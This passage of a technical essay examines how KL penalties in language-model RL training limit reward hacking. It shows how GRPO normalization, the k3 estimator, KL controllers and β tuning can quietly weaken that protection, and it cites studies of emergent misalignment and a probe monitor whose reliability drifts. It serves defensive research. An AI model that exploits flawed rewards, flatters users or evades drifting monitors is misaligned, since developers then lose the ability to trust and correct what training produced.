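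Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, make the stronger claim that staying closer to the reference makes later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of β, then continued with reinforcement learning against a learned reward. Their measure of hacking damage rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

This is weak evidence. With only three values of β, the results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The same β also set the strength of the penalty in the second stage, so the experiment can't isolate its effect in the first. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β makes the model's responses less varied and therefore easier to push toward responses the reward model misjudges. But the three models had almost identical entropy before the second stage, and the entropy of the model with the highest β rose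 slightly during that stage.

### A strong effect on side effects

The best recent evidence for a KL penalty comes from training in which there is no reward to hack. Fine-tuning a model to imitate a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a penalty for moving away from the original model could prevent this in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on bad examples in four fields. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

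| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, with penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty reduced misaligned answers by 90% to 92% on general questions, but by only 31% to 62% in the field that the model was trained on. Each figure comes from a single run, and a language model judged the answers, but the difference appears in all four fields.

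The difference makes sense if the penalty mainly suppresses changes that training doesn't directly encourage. The training data push the model toward bad answers in one field, so they work against the penalty there. They contain no bad answers to general questions, so they counteract it less on those. Reward hacking is more like the behavior within the field, because the reward directly encourages it. This would explain why a KL penalty can work well against side effects but poorly against an exploit that increases the reward.

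The runs by Golechha and colleagues suggest that how well the penalty prevents side effects also depends on its strength or the type of training. After reinforcement learning, their 7-billion-parameter model's average score on tests for broader misalignment was 4.0% with β = 0 and 4.3% with β = 0.02. Kaczér and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1 and supervised fine-tuning, so the two results don't conflict.

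There is also evidence that a penalty can reduce reward hacking itself. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiment with a language model as judge, accuracy collapsed without a penalty but improved with a fixed base-policy penalty.

A strong KL penalty can also block useful learning. Kaczér and colleagues made up algebra problems in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from at most 1% to between 30% and 38%, but with the penalty the model learned nothing. The penalty did much less harm on more realistic tasks. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 87.7% accuracy with the penalty and 90.7% without it. On questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of, accuracy was slightly higher with the penalty.

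Kaczér and colleagues got better results overall by mixing a small amount of carefully chosen safe data into the training. This reduced misaligned answers to general questions by 94% on average, and the model still learned the altered algebra. They also describe the KL defense as fragile, citing a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that broad misalignment appears after only a little training without the penalty.

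## How tuning for stable training weakens the safety argument

Whether a base-policy penalty can limit reward hacking depends heavily on its strength. Developers often set that strength while fixing other problems, such as a collapsing run, stalled learning or a noisy gradient. The usual fixes can change how far the policy may move from the base policy, sometimes even when β stays the same in the configuration file.

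### Choosing β by the training curves

One way to choose β is to try several values and keep the one that trains best. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics using β between 0.05 and 1, and found that lower values gave higher test scores. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that a weak penalty, or none, can improve performance in mathematics, and that other domains benefit from different strengths. A program can check the final answer to most of these mathematics problems, so the higher scores are probably real improvements.

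The same procedure is riskier when the reward has a serious flaw. In the earlier example with three responses, one of which exploits the reward, the best policies at three values of β have these properties:

| β | Average proxy reward | Entropy (nats) | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | −0.63 |
| 0.25 | 2.92 | 0.17 | −4.78 |

A developer who looked only at the reward would choose 0.25. Many developers also watch entropy, because a sharp fall can mean the policy has started to repeat a few responses. That check would rule out 0.25 and favor 0.5, even though that policy is already worse than the base policy. Entropy is higher at 0.5 partly because the exploit has become common. Checking for collapse wouldn't help either, since training could approach all three policies smoothly.

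The gap between proxy and true value appears only in the last column, which a training program can't calculate. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, Verma (2026) mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### Raising a controller's target

Some training programs adjust β automatically to hold total drift near a target. Once the policy reaches the target, the program raises β until further gains in reward no longer outweigh the penalty, and the reward levels off. This looks like stalled learning, and raising the target usually makes the reward rise again.

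In the three-response example, raising the target from 0.10 to 1.20 nats makes the controller lower β from 1 to 0.5. This raises the proxy reward but makes the policy worse than the base policy. The dashboard shows no problem because the measured drift matches the new target.

A high β can make a higher KL target look attractive. If the policy is the best one for its current target, raising the target by one nat adds about β points of proxy reward, but that reward could come from better responses or from an exploit.

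This risk is inferred from how the controller works, not from a documented training run, but the possible damage is easy to estimate. Raising the target from 6 to 10 nats, the two budgets OpenAI used in 2019, increases the maximum probability of a one-in-a-million event from 48% to 76%. In the curves Gao and colleagues fitted, the whole gain in true quality disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence that maximizes it, so doubling a well-chosen target three times would erase the gain.

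### Dividing rewards by their spread

If all responses to a prompt earn similar rewards, the model learns very slowly from them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the gradient vanishes as the variance of the reward approaches zero. GRPO compensates by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends this division as a way to adapt the update size to each prompt.

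With the penalty in the loss, the objective for one prompt becomes

```
r/σ  −  β · KL(π‖π₀)   =   (1/σ) · [ r  −  βσ · KL(π‖π₀) ]
```

For a fixed σ, the factor outside the brackets changes the size of each update but not the best policy. In the original reward units, the penalty's coefficient is therefore βσ. With β = 1 and σ = 0.25, that coefficient is 0.25, which raises the probability of the exploiting response in the three-response example from 1.7% to 96.3%.

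Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, use the same equivalence deliberately. They want a model that succeeds at least once in k attempts, and show that this is equivalent to giving each prompt its own β. With k = 4, the coefficient is about β/4 for a prompt where the trained model almost always fails and 2β for one where it succeeds half the time. This directs learning toward hard problems but, like Hong and colleagues' rule, it also weakens the penalty on rare successes that may be exploits.

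GRPO's normalization also gives each prompt a different effective KL coefficient. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate s, the standard deviation σ is √(s(1 − s)), which is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and 0.1 at 1%. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) calculates that when β is large, the best policy's divergence from the base policy, KL(π₀‖π), is about p(1 − p)/(2β²) without normalization and 1/(2β²) with it, where p is the base policy's success rate. At a success rate of 1%, normalization makes the divergence about 100 times as large.

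The success rate changes during training, and σ changes with it. With large groups and an exact penalty gradient, the reward and the penalty balance when

```
log-odds of success under π  −  log-odds of success under π₀   =   1 / (β·σ)
```

where σ comes from the current policy. Solving this for β = 1 gives the following success rates, assuming that training starts from the base policy:

| Success rate of the base policy | After training, raw reward | After training, normalized reward |
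|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 6.1% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 15% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% |
| 50% | 73% | 100% |

"Success" here means any response that the checker accepts, so the first row could describe an exploit. Normalization makes it more than 20 times as common as it would be with the raw reward and the same β. In the last row, the reward and the penalty never balance, because σ shrinks as failures become rare, which keeps the reward's effect larger than the penalty's. In practice, most groups contain no example of a very rare response, so training may never find it.

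Subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before dividing by σ avoids this problem within a single prompt, because σ then divides both terms. But *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that the strength of the penalty still varies from prompt to prompt and during training.

These differences make published coefficients hard to compare. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that GRPO divides by σ, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO changes which groups contribute to the update. The formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* also leaves out the division. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, σ is 0.43, so β = 0.04 in a run that divides by σ is equivalent to about 0.017 in one that doesn't.

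Normalization can also give an unreliable reward a large influence despite its small weight. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a short answer earns 0.01. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong but 4 are short, GRPO gives each short answer an advantage of about 1.7, the same as it would give a correct answer in a group with 4 correct ones. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found that reducing the weight of a secondary reward delayed the loss of accuracy but didn't prevent it. In one of their examples, a model trained with a bonus for brevity gave a wrong eight-token answer to a difficult remainder problem.

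### Estimating the penalty with less noise

A training program can't calculate KL(π‖π₀) over every possible response, so it estimates the divergence from sampled tokens. Let ρ be a sampled token's probability under the base policy divided by its probability under the current policy. Developers commonly use three estimators, which John Schulman described:

```
k1  =  −log ρ
k2  =  ½ · (log ρ)²
k3  =  ρ − 1 − log ρ
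```

The average of k1 over tokens from the current policy is exactly the KL divergence, but individual values can be negative and vary widely. The extra term in k3, ρ − 1, averages to zero, so k3 has the same average as k1, but it is never negative and usually varies much less. For two normal distributions whose means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, the KL divergence is 0.005 nats. The standard deviation is 20 times that value for k1 and about 1.4 times for k3. The average of k2 approximates the KL divergence only when the two policies are close.

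*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that GRPO uses k3 because its lower variance and non-negative values "help stabilize training". These properties are a good reason to measure the divergence with k3, but they are not enough to justify putting k3 in the loss, where training uses the estimator's gradient.

The current policy determines which tokens the program samples, and ordinary automatic differentiation ignores this effect. An estimator can therefore have the right average and the wrong gradient. For each sampled token, the gradient of log π is multiplied by a weight that depends on the estimator:

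| Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|
| Intended penalty | log(π/π₀) |
| k1 in the loss | 1 |
| k2 in the loss | log(π/π₀) |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − π₀/π |

When k1 is in the loss, the gradient does not depend on the base policy. Putting k1 in the reward gives the intended gradient. *From Estimation to Optimization*, a blog post about a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, explains that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss have the same gradient.

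The error in k3 matters most for behavior that the base policy rarely shows. Suppose the current policy flatters the user half the time. The pull on the log-odds of flattery is proportional to the difference between the weights for a flattering and a plain answer:

| Base policy's rate of flattery | Intended pull | Pull with k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 1.96 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 2.00 |

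The intended pull triples between the last two rows, while the pull from k3 barely changes. The safety argument requires the penalty to be much stronger against behavior that the base policy almost never shows, and using k3 in the loss removes most of that difference.

Tang and Munos give the policy that results when k3 in the loss replaces the intended penalty:

```
π(y)  =  β · π₀(y) / ( λ − r(y) )
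```

Here λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-response example, this formula gives very different results from the intended penalty:

| β | Exploiting response, intended penalty | Exploiting response, k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 19.8% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 91% |

With k3 in the loss, β would have to be about 3 to hold the exploit at 1.7%. At β = 0.25, k3 does slightly better than the intended penalty because it keeps ordinary responses from becoming very rare, but the policy still exploits the reward nearly every time.

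Another problem arises because a real response contains many tokens. Tang and Munos point out that a loss calculated separately for each token ignores how that token affects the divergence later in the response. Suppose a common word usually leads into an exploit that the base policy would almost never write. The loss penalizes the unusual tokens that follow but doesn't discourage the word that led to them. This also applies to k2 in the loss.

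Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both positions, using each batch for only one policy version:

| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | As intended | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

A developer who checked only for stability would accept either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, although they produce different policies. At β = 0.05, the models trained with k1 in the reward also scored higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, by 19% in relative terms for the Qwen model and about 4% for the Llama model. These tests measured ability, so they don't show how much either penalty reduced reward hacking.

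Fixing an unstable estimator can also correct the penalty's gradient. When the current policy gives a token a far lower probability than the base policy does, k3 puts a very large weight on that token's gradient. If the probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.00001, the weight is about −50,000, compared with −10.8 for the intended penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* identifies this as a cause of unstable training. DeepSeek fixed it by multiplying k3 by π/π_old and differentiating the product, which gives the correct average gradient for each token. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives a similar correction. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) switched from k3 to k2 for stability, and k2 also has the correct gradient.

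These corrections assume that the program adjusts for any responses sampled from an older version of the policy. If it doesn't, even k2 has a biased gradient.

### Watching only the latest update

Divergence from the sampling policy is a useful warning of instability, and a program can measure it without keeping the base policy in memory. DeepSeek-V3.2's training program measures it for each response as the average log ratio between the sampling and current policies. If a response has a negative advantage and this average exceeds a threshold, δ, the program excludes the response from the reward term.

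This measurement restarts with every batch, so a dashboard that showed nothing else would look steady while total drift grew. It would still look steady if the only addition were the divergence from a recently reset reference.

Such a dashboard would miss one of the failures in Verma's catalog, in which the reward and the divergence from the frozen base model both climb while the score on held-out problems falls. Verma recommends keeping the reference fixed and strengthening the penalty.

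Measuring total drift doesn't have to slow training much. A developer could occasionally load the base policy, score a sample of current responses and unload it. If the log ratio has a standard deviation of 10 nats across responses, a sample of 400 gives the average to within about half a nat.

### When a stabilizer becomes a safety claim

The opposite error starts with a penalty that is necessary for training. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on number puzzles while response generation lagged well behind the updates. Some runs were unstable without a KL penalty, but adding one with β = 0.005 stabilized them, whether it used k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss.

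The size of this penalty was chosen in a test of stability. The penalty could easily be described as a safeguard too, because it has the standard form, it refers to the initial model, and the run may fail without it. At β = 0.005, however, the penalty for making a one-in-a-million exploit certain would be about 0.07 points, while a successful answer earns 1 point. Keeping that exploit below 1% would require a β of about 0.11, more than 20 times as large, according to the formula for the best policy.

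Shah and colleagues' result supports their claim about stability. To support a safety claim, researchers would need to train on a reward with a known flaw and compare true quality without the penalty and with it at the same β. The much smaller penalty in *Ring-Zero* would need the same test.

Confusing the two purposes can also lead engineers to remove a safeguard. If they find a better fix for the instability, such as excluding outdated responses, the KL penalty no longer seems necessary. They can remove it and see no change in the training curves, even if it was also limiting reward hacking.

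### Why the change may still be worth making

An unstable run isn't safer than a stable one. A collapsed model is useless, and when training is erratic, the quality of the final model may depend on exactly when the run stopped. But stronger penalties also have drawbacks, such as the lower mathematics scores. Developers with a reliable checker and good held-out tests may reasonably decide that a strong penalty isn't worth the loss in performance.

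A better reward can also do more than a penalty, because it removes the incentive to exploit the reward. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues gave credit for brevity only when the answer was correct. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 58.1% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22.0% when the rewards for correctness and brevity were added together. Its responses were 44% shorter than those of a model trained for correctness alone.

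Monitoring is another option. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested a penalty based on a probe, a small classifier that detects reward hacking from a model's internal activations. In one run, the penalty completely suppressed reward hacking. But the model's internal representations still drifted, about half as much as in typical runs where hacking and drift occurred together. The researchers concluded that the probe would probably misclassify reward hacks if they appeared later in that run. A monitor can work well while gradually becoming less reliable, so developers need to check it during training.

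These alternatives are good reasons to weaken the base-policy penalty, but only if developers have put them in place and tested them on the reward in question.

### Keeping the two purposes separate

Four practices would make it much harder to weaken the penalty by accident.

- **Use separate settings.** One should limit each update and the other should limit total drift, so that a developer can fix instability without changing β.
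- **Keep the original base policy for measurement.** The penalty's reference can move, but the measurement of total drift should always start from the same model.
- **Log both divergences.** Either one can look normal while the other grows.
- **Choose β with a held-out measure of true quality.** This could be human ratings, a stricter checker or a judge that played no part in training. It should not share the proxy's known flaws, and comparing many runs on the same measure will gradually turn it into another proxy.

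Separate settings are already common. *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses β for the base policy and ε and δ for the sampling policy. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) has a clipping range and a separate coefficient for a penalty toward a fixed reference.

In their experiments with resets, Ackermann and colleagues plotted quality against divergence from the initial model. Lambert's OLMo example includes a log of total drift even though β was zero. Recipes that clearly report both divergences are harder to find. DeepSeek's account of its algorithm explains how the program measures divergence from the sampling policy but gives no figures for total drift.

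Choosing β by true quality is easiest in experiments with a gold reward model, like those of Gao and colleagues. In ordinary training, Qi and colleagues came close by using an outside benchmark to choose which version of a model to report, but they didn't use it to set β. DeepSeek adjusts the penalty's strength for each domain according to performance. If performance means accuracy on held-out mathematics problems, it reasonably measures true quality in mathematics, but it wouldn't reveal reward hacking in tasks that a language model scores.

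None of these publications appears to combine all four practices. To judge a published β, a reader also needs to know whether the program divided rewards by σ, which KL estimator it used and whether the penalty was in the reward or the loss. Two runs that both report β = 0.04 but differ in these details could have penalties of very different strength.
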